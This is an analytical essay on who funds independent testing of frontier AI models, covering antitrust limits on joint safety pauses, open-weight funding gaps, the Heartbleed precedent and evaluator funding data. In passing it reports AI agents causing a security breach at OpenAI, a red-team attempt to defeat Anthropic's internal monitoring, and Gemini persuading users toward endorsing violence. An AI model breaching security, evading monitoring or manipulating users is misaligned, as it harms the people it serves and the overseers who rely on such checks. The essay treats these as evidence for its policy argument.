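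Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that industry influence would make AI rules too weak. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One, an economist, said the idea of regulatory barriers made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. A $5 million audit would indeed add only 0.5 per cent to that. Another doubted that companies were seeking such barriers, since they had not yet turned AI into a successful business, but this is no longer true of Anthropic or OpenAI.

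The burden therefore depends on who pays. It is trivial for a new company that can afford to train a frontier model, but heavy for a small one that adapts existing models. Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires only large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Tam's *United States*. Illinois will introduce annual independent audits in 2028.

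The content of the tests may be a more serious barrier than their price. Callander warns that the first companies in a market can lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which pushes newcomers to copy it. A leader that pays to develop the industry's safety tests could gain this advantage without lobbying, since it would naturally design them around the models it knows. An entrant with a safer but unfamiliar design might then do badly on the tests.

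R Street answers that private overseers should compete, since users would abandon those whose assurances proved worthless. Competition would help if users chose the overseer, but when the developer chooses, overseers can also compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies, one of R Street's examples, commonly charge the companies whose debt they rate.

### Antitrust limits on joint oversight

If several companies paid an examiner together, the examiner would depend less on any one of them. But when a few rivals hold most of a market, cooperation between them raises suspicion of collusion.

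Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

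Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a formal agreement to stop looks much like a limit on output. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments and penalties that would make a pause effective would also be evidence of an agreement.

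Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An engineers' association once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

Sharing information about threats is much safer legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by federal agencies that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Officials also seem willing to accept joint safety testing, but discussions of release dates or the pace of development are riskier. The law thus gives companies more freedom to work together to protect their industry than to delay their products,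 even though protecting the public may require delay.

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, shows how cooperation can come to serve members' own interests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of the founders were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models by collecting the models' answers. This may be legitimate, but the companies themselves are the most obvious beneficiaries.

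Companies also lack clear guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaborations issued in 2000, and in February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The old guidelines included a "safe harbour" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, and ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore it. Collaborations outside the safe harbour weren't automatically illegal. In the illustration, a group gains from paying for testing only if it receives more than 20 per cent of the benefit, so if benefits match market shares, every group willing to pay would be too big for the safe harbour.

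A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026 and a month later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Just Security notes that such reviews often take months. They also don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

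Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, and one warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards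 that restrict competition.

Lehane's account suggests that the law is a smaller obstacle to sharing safety information than Amodei's request implies. The law is still a serious obstacle to an agreement to delay several companies' products after a bad test result.

### Why a company might still want strict findings

Exposure should count only losses that the firm would otherwise have avoided. Suppose there is an even chance that the fault will become known anyway, through an accident or a leak, and do the same damage. The 40 per cent firm's exposure to strict testing then falls from 30 to 15, leaving it with a net gain of 5. It now prefers strict testing to mild testing, which would gain it 3.

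Legal liability can give firms a reason not to weaken the oversight they pay for. In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use advanced AI. Officials highlighted independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). A company that skips such testing may therefore have more trouble defending itself later. But the department also said that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026). New York has a new AI enforcement unit and, from January 2027, a law that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents promptly. The state's attorney general has also encouraged AI employees to come forward as whistleblowers, according to Crowell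 & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

Liability can also discourage testing. A report that describes a danger in detail is useful to anyone who later sues the company, especially if the company released the model anyway.

A reputation for honesty is valuable to an examiner when customers can tell strict examiners from lenient ones. A bank choosing between AI suppliers may investigate who tested each model and how. It has less reason to investigate risks to strangers, so reputation does more to keep product testing honest than to protect the public.

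Expert staff are hard to replace, and they may care about those strangers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause model training. So a large company will sometimes accept a costly delay, but a real break-in prompted this one, and the employees who wanted a way to slow down turned to the government for help.

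Amodei has also called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block unsafe releases. In *What Dario Wanted*, a commentator writing as pastormiles asks what he would gain from this. The rules might create a barrier to entry. They might also make Anthropic less likely to lose customers during a delay, because no rival could skip the tests. A company could therefore sincerely support strict oversight for everyone while refusing to buy it alone. Its position on the details would help show which motive was stronger, since a company that mainly wanted to keep out rivals would have little reason to support exemptions for small firms or to let someone else choose its examiner.

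## Whether dispersed and open-weight markets can fund oversight

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so nobody has to appoint an examiner. The developer can't limit testing to a friendly firm or keep an embarrassing report secret. Critics of open release worry about funding, because the developer earns nothing from most uses of the model and each user has too small a stake to pay for thorough testing.

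### From publication to product

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights. It will sell access through its own website, but nine-tenths of the model's use will happen on the computers of other companies, which will pay it nothing. If a year of outside testing costs 20 and is worth a total of 100 to everyone who earns money from the model, the developer receives about 10 of that value and has no commercial reason to pay for the testing.

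Once an open-weight developer publishes a model, it also loses the chance to hold the model back if a test goes badly, because it can't recall other people's copies of the weights. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it and withdraw it when something goes wrong.

A hosting company charges for access to an open-weight model. Dozens of competitors offer the same model, so the company's margin is thin, and any test results it paid for and published would help its competitors just as much. A small software firm then downloads the weights and trains them further on pharmacy records to make an assistant for pharmacists. Extra training can improve a model in one respect and damage it in another, a problem *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) compares to a game of whack-a-mole. The original developer never sees the altered version. The software firm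 checks whether the assistant answers pharmacists correctly, but it has little reason to check whether the assistant could now give a stranger instructions for a nerve agent.

Finally, a chain of pharmacies buys the assistant, perhaps without knowing which model it uses. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, the chain can complain to the software firm, which can retrain its own copy of the model. The model's developer may first hear of the accident from a news story that names the model.

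All versions of an open-weight model share a name, and so a reputation. Someone else's altered copy can cause a scandal however carefully the developer tests the original, so testing earns the developer less goodwill than it would if the model were closed. The developer can also blame whoever altered the model, which shields it from some of the consequences of its own carelessness.

An open developer loses few sales when a strict examiner delays its free model, so it has less to fear from one. But the developer in this example gains only 10 from testing that costs 20, so it would decline to pay for testing even if a delay lost it no sales.

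Legal liability would also affect open developers differently. In Tsoy's model, moving liability for accidents from customers to the provider leaves safety spending unchanged, because the provider raises its access fee. An open developer can't do that when most users pay no fee. If held liable, it might test more or stop publishing weights.

A very large company such as Meta could afford the testing even if it released its models openly, so open release reduces the incentive to pay for testing more than it reduces the ability to pay. In a dispersed market of closed developers, each developer collects fees but, like the fifty firms in the earlier illustration, is too small to gain from paying for the testing by itself.

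### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, has had the same funding problem for much longer. OpenSSL, for example, is a free package that encrypts traffic between computers, such as a password sent to a bank. Companies build it into their own products, much as the software firm above built a model into its assistant.

As of 2014, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project and is quoted in eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* A column in ACM Queue estimated that this would buy roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time each year to maintain more than half a million lines of code. At the $250 an hour that Marquess's foundation charged for consulting, it would have bought eight hours.

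The project's income also included money the foundation earned from consulting and support, though the foundation never took in more than $1 million in total in a year. Most customers paid for particular features rather than general upkeep or code review. US Defense Department agencies had spent substantial sums over a decade to get OpenSSL certified for government use, but in Marquess's view this did nothing for its overall quality. Only one member of the team had no other job.

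At the end of 2011 the team accepted a new feature from a doctoral student. It let one computer check that a connection was still working by sending another a short message and asking for it back. Each request included the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. One of the four core developers had reviewed the code and missed the mistake.

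The flawed version came out in March 2012. Google's security team and Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently discovered the flaw about two years later, and it became public as Heartbleed on 7 April 2014. By one estimate, it affected half a million secure web servers, about 17 per cent of those with certificates from trusted authorities. Cisco found it in 78 of its products. Hackers used it to steal security keys from an American hospital chain, then took the records of 4.5 million patients.

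### Who paid after the disaster

About 200 people sent donations in the week after the disclosure, mostly $5 or $10. SDxCentral (2014) reported that Nokia's network business then made the largest single contribution in the project's history, spread over two years.

Most of the new money came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund that the nonprofit Linux Foundation ran for neglected open-source projects. Ars Technica listed 13 companies that each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Intel. Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security* counted 12. Five more backers had joined by the end of May, when the Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the fund would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit of the code. By then the total had reached $5.4 million,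 according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) replaced the initiative in 2020. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in new grants, which OpenSSF and a sister programme would manage. The sister programme had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. The announcement named seven funders, but they amount to five companies because it listed Google DeepMind separately from Google and GitHub separately from Microsoft.

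| When | Who gave | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | Donors | about $2,000 a year | OpenSSL |
| The week after disclosure | about 200 individuals | about $9,000 | OpenSSL |
| April 2014 | 12 or 13 companies | at least $3.6 million (if 12) or $3.9 million (if 13) over three years | several projects |
| By the end of May 2014 | those companies and five more | $5.4 million | several projects |
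| March 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million | open-source security generally |

Dispersion may explain this, since millions of users could each have waited for somebody else to pay. The difference between $9,000 from individuals and more than $3 million from a dozen or so companies fits Olson's view that a few members with large stakes will act when a large group won't.

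But those companies could have paid before Heartbleed. The pay of two programmers was trivial for Google or Microsoft, and each probably stood to lose more than that from a serious flaw in OpenSSL. This looks like one of Olson's privileged groups, yet no company paid until the damage was public. Some may have hoped another company would pay, but it seems more likely that hardly anyone had asked who maintained the code. Heartbleed changed what the companies believed the benefit was worth, but not any company's share of it.

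The case therefore counts against both sides. There was very little money before the disaster, even though there were large beneficiaries, and there would have been very little afterward without them. This is worrying for AI, where the first disaster may do far more damage than Heartbleed did.

OpenSSL is also an easy case in that it wasn't these companies' own product, so an audit that found more flaws in it would not have embarrassed them much. They mainly had to overcome the temptation to free-ride, while a company that pays for tests of its own model must also accept the risk that the results will embarrass it.

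The initiative paid for the two developers for only three years, according to *Using Conway's Law for good* (2025). Since 2020, OpenSSL's main income has come from support contracts. These are a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, because a company that buys one gets help that other users don't. The money also helps maintain the shared code. An open-weight developer or host could likewise sell help with safe deployment and spend part of the income on testing. It is doubtful whether the testing would cover dangers to outsiders, since OpenSSL's customers before Heartbleed had mostly paid for what they themselves needed.

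The 2026 grants are more encouraging, because no disaster on the scale of Heartbleed prompted them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said they were a response to a surge in security reports written with AI. But the grants are small compared with what companies spend on their own products. Anthropic has promised sixteen times as much, $200 million a year, for Accenture's examination of its models. Six months after the grants, OpenSSF still said that funding models were inadequate for public package registries, the sites from which programmers download shared code, even as companies pledged more money for them (Woollacott (2026), *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*).

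### The case for testing without permission

Defenders of openness can reply that Heartbleed shows their system working, though slowly. Google and Codenomicon did not need permission to examine OpenSSL, and nobody could have stopped them from publishing what they found.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an early version of this argument about AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that published weights make models more transparent and spread the power to decide how models behave, but accepted that developers can't easily monitor what people do with them. They also found too little research to tell how much open models add to the risk of misuse beyond what existing technology allows.

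Under the earlier condition for paying, F × V > C + E, an outsider who tests an open model has no exposure (E), because the product isn't theirs. A university group gains from finding a fault that might lose the developer a month of sales. The cost (C) is also lower. The group doesn't have to negotiate for access, and it can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it to see how easily the safeguards come off, and repeat the tests a year later on exactly the same model.

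Numbers help as well. If fifty testers each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92 per cent. That may well beat one expensive examiner chosen by the developer. But if all fifty run the same published test, they are really one tester, and the chance goes back to 5 per cent. OpenSSL's code was open to the whole world for two years while the flaw was in it. Many people could have looked, and perhaps each assumed that others already had.

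Quirke and colleagues want to build this kind of checking into the market. They propose that users draw on thousands of specialised models instead of a few general ones. Independent "judge" systems would rate the models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias, and a "router" would send each question to the model with the best record. They argue that leading developers have an incentive to under-evaluate and under-report risks so they can release models sooner. Most of the team works at Martian, which makes routers and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

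Under the proposal, some money could come from a router that charged each user a fraction of a cent and pooled thousands of these small payments into a budget for testing. The router's operator would also have a reason to test strictly, because a user who got a bad answer could move to another router. But users would be paying for good answers to their own questions, so a judge that rated models on whether they helped other people build weapons would cost the operator money without making most customers any happier. And the router itself would need oversight if it came to handle most of the world's questions.

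Some defenders also claim that a market of many developers needs less oversight because no single firm has much power. This is convincing for harms that come from the firm, such as buying political influence or hiding what it knows, but much less so for harms that come from the model. A model that can help to make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a company with 2 per cent of the market publishes it, and nobody can take it back once it is published.

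### When nobody can act on a finding

Making a system open to inspection doesn't provide the money to inspect it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, told IT Brew that even the 500 most used open-source projects usually have between one and five developers each (*Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech*, 2026).

However, AI is making inspection much cheaper. AWS reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 vulnerabilities published in the main public catalogue between January and 29 October 2026, up from about 39,300 at the same point in 2025. A large share concern open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers have to read each report, write a fix and release it.

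Some of those volunteers can't keep up. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported bugs after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed him, according to Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026). Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of findings. IT Brew cites 5,803 vulnerabilities published for the Linux kernel in 2025, of which attackers are known to have exploited one. Skilled people who already have too much to do must sort the urgent reports from the rest.

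Oversight includes being able to prompt a correction, and flaws are easier to correct in open software than in open-weight models. The team fixed Heartbleed with a few lines of code that checked the length of the message, and released the fix on the day of the disclosure. A dangerous ability in a model isn't contained in particular lines of code, so the developer may have to retrain the model and still can't be sure that the ability is gone.

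Even an easy repair helps only those who install it. More than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable to the Heartbleed flaw in late June 2014, and a search in July 2019 found over 91,000 devices that were still vulnerable. Their owners had good reason to install the repair, since the flaw put their own data at risk. Someone who downloaded a model because it would help with a crime would want to keep the unrepaired copy.

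A finding about an open-weight model can still be useful after release. The developer can change the next version, hosts can stop offering the old one, and careful businesses can switch to another model. These responses can help ordinary users of hosted services most and do least against someone running a private copy, so testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it.

### Chip makers, clouds and hosts as payers

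Some companies earn money from open models they don't own. Economists call products complements if people use them together, such as printers and ink. The seller of one gains when the other becomes cheaper or better. A chip maker gains from good free models because people need chips to run them, and a cloud company gains because it rents out the chips.

The companies behind the 2026 grants are in this position with open-source software. Google builds its Android phone system on Linux, Amazon's customers run Linux in its cloud, and OpenAI manages its large models with Kubernetes, another open-source program. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell the kind of tools that produce the flood of bug reports, so their grants partly make up for a burden that AI has placed on other people.

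Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a chip maker receives 30 per cent of the benefit from testing open models. It gains 30 from testing that costs 20, so it pays, even though no developer would. If the tests show that one model is unsafe and customers switch to another that runs on the same chips, the chip maker loses nothing. It therefore risks less than the developer would by hiring a stricter examiner.

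That changes if a test suggests that nobody should publish models of a certain kind. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such a result, which would cost the chip maker 50 in lost sales. The expected loss of 15 turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 5. A chip maker is therefore more likely to pay for tests that compare models than for tests that might shrink the whole market. Cloud companies have more complicated interests. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, so they might profit from a report that frightened customers away from open models.

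The chip designer Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the best-known site for publishing and downloading open models. The combined company would have a large stake in open models, plenty of money and some ability to act on oversight findings. Hugging Face could require test results before listing a model, put a warning on the model's page, or remove it. These steps wouldn't affect copies already downloaded, and developers could publish elsewhere, but most ordinary users would probably see the warning.

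It would also bring concentration back. There might be thousands of developers, none with much power, but one company would sell most of the chips they used and run the site where they published. Corrigan lists computing resources and distribution channels among the chokepoints, and Nvidia would have a strong position in both. It could favour models that ran best on its chips, or pay for the kind of testing least likely to reduce demand for those chips.

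Whoever paid for such tests would still have less control over the results than a closed developer has. Anyone who doubted Nvidia's findings on an open model could download the same weights and rerun the tests, if they could afford to.

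## Who pays for outside evaluation of AI models today

Olson's theory predicts that the largest AI developers will pay for a good deal of outside evaluation because they gain the most from it. But their exposure also gives them a reason to run the tests themselves and choose what to publish. Until Anthropic announced its contract with Accenture in September 2026, the public record fitted the second possibility better, because developers did most of the testing in-house and donors supplied most of the known money for outside evaluators.

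### Evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most direct evidence. The researchers matched every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it, then looked for that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves.

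The cards reported about 353 in-house evaluations and 166 outside ones, or averages of 4.7 and 2.2 per card. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones recurred across developers, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Their funding came from a small set of donors, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Funding can be concentrated even when the developer market is not, since one rich donor could support every evaluator in an industry of fifty small developers.

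A count of evaluations also doesn't show how much work went into each. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced models, finished a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. Three weeks of such work counts the same as an afternoon with a standard set of questions. The count also excludes anything not reported in the cards, including in-house tests that a developer never published and outside tests of a model after its release.

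Some outside work is also closer to temporary help than to scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large developers, describes three reasons they may bring in outsiders: to confirm their own results, for example by repeating a test or checking its design; to try different methods, such as attacking the safeguards; or to add specialists or extra staff during a busy period. A biologist who designs a test for a developer's own team is an outsider, but may have no say in what the developer publishes or does about the result. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal ones and don't replace them.

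Outsiders have also mostly examined models rather than companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the work as voluntary, limited to a few developers, and concerned mainly with what models can do, with less attention to security and governance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards there are good enough. Companies have therefore bought the least oversight where it would protect the public from the companies themselves.

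### What the disclosures leave out

The mapping includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and even a fairly open evaluator discloses some kinds of money more fully than others. For example, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests of mathematical ability, gives dates and amounts in *Funders* for most donations of $70,000 or more. It also lists paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but not the amounts. Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but outsiders can't work out how much it would lose if one of these companies stopped hiring it.

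Epoch has received about $50 million since 2022 in donations with a published amount, and about $48 million of that, or 96 per cent, came from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. If Epoch's donors were firms in a market, the HHI would be about 9,100, compared with 10,000 for a monopoly.

Some support comes as free use of AI models instead of money. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" to run their models. Testing an AI agent on long tasks can use many tokens, so this support may be worth a lot, but it wouldn't appear in a list of grants.

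Evaluators probably depend on developers more than disclosed funding suggests. Donors often announce their grants, while companies often keep commercial contracts confidential, so disclosures are likely to miss more company money than donor money.

### Amounts and dates

The main sums on record differ in kind as well as in size.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, through the Audacious Project | METR and RAND | about $38 million | October 2024 |
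| Donors | AVERI | $7.5 million | by January 2026 |
| Donors and others | METR | about $71 million in commitments | six months to August 2026 |
| Investors | Vals AI | $40 million | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Accenture | at least $1 billion over five years | September 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 |

The table omits developers' own test teams because their cost is hard to separate from the much larger research budgets that cover their wages and computing power. It also omits the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. Such a shared fund is the nearest equivalent in AI to Olson's intermediate group, in which a few members split a cost that none would pay alone.

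**Donors.** The Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, gave money for tests that any frontier developer could use before releasing a model, and for methods that RAND, a research organisation, and METR would share with other researchers (RAND, 2024). This work is close to a pure public good. About $17 million of the money was for METR's work (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Its donors included employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

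Donors can also stop giving. Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works with developers on safety, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to an anonymous newsletter, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and drew on its savings. The drop in revenue may exaggerate the loss of funding, because American nonprofits often record all of a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job.

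Much of the donors' wealth came from technology companies. Coefficient Giving's main funder is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, depends mainly on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment round in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its grade three times despite this connection. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which the newsletter estimates could come to $37.8 billion. That estimate rests on guesses about the founders' shareholdings, and the newsletter gives conflicting figures for some other totals.

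If even 1 per cent of that reached evaluators, it would be about $378 million, more than five times METR's commitments. The fortunes that concentration creates could therefore fund oversight even if the companies contributed nothing. This funding doesn't depend on Olson's condition, because donors don't expect a share of the benefit. But evaluators could still depend on people whose wealth rises and falls with the company being evaluated.

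**Investors.** The company Vals AI tests whether models can do professional work, such as legal research or analyzing financial documents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Investing in Vals* that their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led the company's $40 million funding round because buyers need to know which model suits their work and can't rely on the sellers' own scores. Vals AI said its revenue had grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*.

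This is good evidence that buyers can pay for some testing without donors, though the testing is the narrow, commercially useful kind that Leicht expects them to pay for.

Governments fund some private evaluators. METR has received funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law. Private money also supports government oversight. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, says the European office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards. It therefore gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two nonprofits that test whether models manipulate people.

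FAR.AI, a small nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. The disclosure prompted Google to build its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

### METR's commitments and the developers' revenue

CNBC (2026) compared METR's $71 million with the $13.6 million in contributions it received in 2024. The $71 million is more than five times as large and was raised in half the time, but donors can spread a commitment over several years, while the 2024 figure covers one. If the donors paid the $71 million over three years, it would come to about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times the 2024 figure.

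Either way, the sum is tiny compared with the industry's revenue. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and one unnamed source put OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion.

$26.96 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $293 million a day

$71 million ÷ $293 million ≈ 0.24 of a day

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in revenue equal to METR's $71 million in just under six hours. OpenAI's revenue figure is unreliable, but even Anthropic alone would have taken in that amount in a little over nine hours.

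This arithmetic reflects METR's small size rather than stinginess by the developers, since METR wouldn't have accepted their money. The Accenture contract, at $200 million a year, is a better guide to what a large developer will pay. Its annual value exceeds the two-year total of all the other sums in the table, about $179 million. Supporters of concentration can fairly point out that no donor has matched it, but the money is only planned, and most of it is due years from now.

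METR's main shortage may be researchers rather than money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it had trouble finding enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had about 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Paying 35 people that top salary would cost $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would cover their salaries for four years, excluding computing and other costs.

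Large developers and outside evaluators hire from the same small group of researchers. When developers bid up pay, they raise the cost of oversight for everyone else (C in Olson's condition). Concentrated profits may therefore increase funding for in-house testing while making independent testing harder to staff.

### Outside tests of open-weight models

Evaluators can test open-weight models without an invitation, which might lead them to test these models more than closed ones. The evidence that they do is stronger for bias, privacy and similar harms than for catastrophic risks.

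*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, developers tested both their own models and other companies'. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects, including bias, hateful content, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

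An earlier version of the survey, from November 2025 and with 183 later sources, gave outside evaluations an average score of 2.62 and developers' own reports 0.72. Part of the gap arises because developers scored zero for any subject they ignored, while outsiders' averages cover only the subjects they chose to evaluate. The developers' scores are easier to compare with one another. The last column below totals that version's counts of outside evaluations by subject.

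| Developer | Leading models | Average detail of its own reports (0 to 3) | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | closed | 0.74 | 518 |
| Google | closed | 1.17 | 216 |
| Anthropic | closed | 0.51 | 179 |
| Meta | open | 1.18 | 430 |
| Mistral | mostly open | 0.32 | 214 |
| DeepSeek | open | 0.77 | 66 |
| Z.ai | open | 0.29 | 40 |

Openness explains little of the difference in how many outside evaluations developers attract. OpenAI and Meta attracted the most, though OpenAI kept its leading models closed and Meta published its own. DeepSeek and Z.ai attracted far fewer, although anyone could download their models. Reuel and colleagues think outsiders mostly test whatever is popular. This makes it less likely that publishing a model's weights will by itself attract testers.

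The last column can't show how many outside tests each major release received. A leaderboard that compares twenty models adds at least twenty evaluations to the total, and developers with more releases have more models to test. The data also doesn't include who paid for each evaluation. Academics and nonprofits did much of the work, so universities, governments and donors probably paid most of the cost.

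The survey offers some support for the view that size helps. Google and Meta, the largest companies in the table by total sales, published the most detailed reports. But Meta described its bias tests thoroughly when it released its early Llama models and only vaguely when it released Llama 4, though it had not become smaller or poorer in the meantime. One employee of a commercial developer told the researchers that such evaluations happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad.

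Outsiders couldn't fill every gap. The survey found no outside evaluations of working conditions among data labellers and content moderators, and developers mentioned the subject in only 12 per cent of their reports. Outsiders can't study these conditions from published weights, which contain no record of who labelled the data or how much those workers earned.

Some of the researchers had worked on models in the survey, and one of its three lead authors works for Hugging Face, which distributes open models. The researchers disclosed the first conflict and scored every report by the same rules. Their searches ended in October 2025, so the survey covers none of the models released in 2026. It also leaves out joint tests with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, because these mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons.

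Most of the outside work on record for those dangers covers closed models. METR's *Updates* lists eight assessments of individual companies' models or safeguards between March and early November 2026, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. The list's only assessment of an open-weight release dates from October 2025, when METR described its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss. Meta did take part in a wider METR study of risks from AI agents in early 2026, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

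METR may have concentrated on these two companies because their models are the most capable, not because the companies are large or keep their models closed. It has also tested at least one Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on a copy that another company hosted. Government institutes and universities test models too, so METR's list can't show how much outside testing the open-weight releases of 2026 received.

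A fair comparison would record, for each major release of 2026, closed or open, how many outsiders tested it for serious dangers, who paid them, and whether the developer published its own results. System cards alone can't provide this, because universities test downloaded models after the developer has written the card, and a count based on cards would omit any developer that doesn't publish one.

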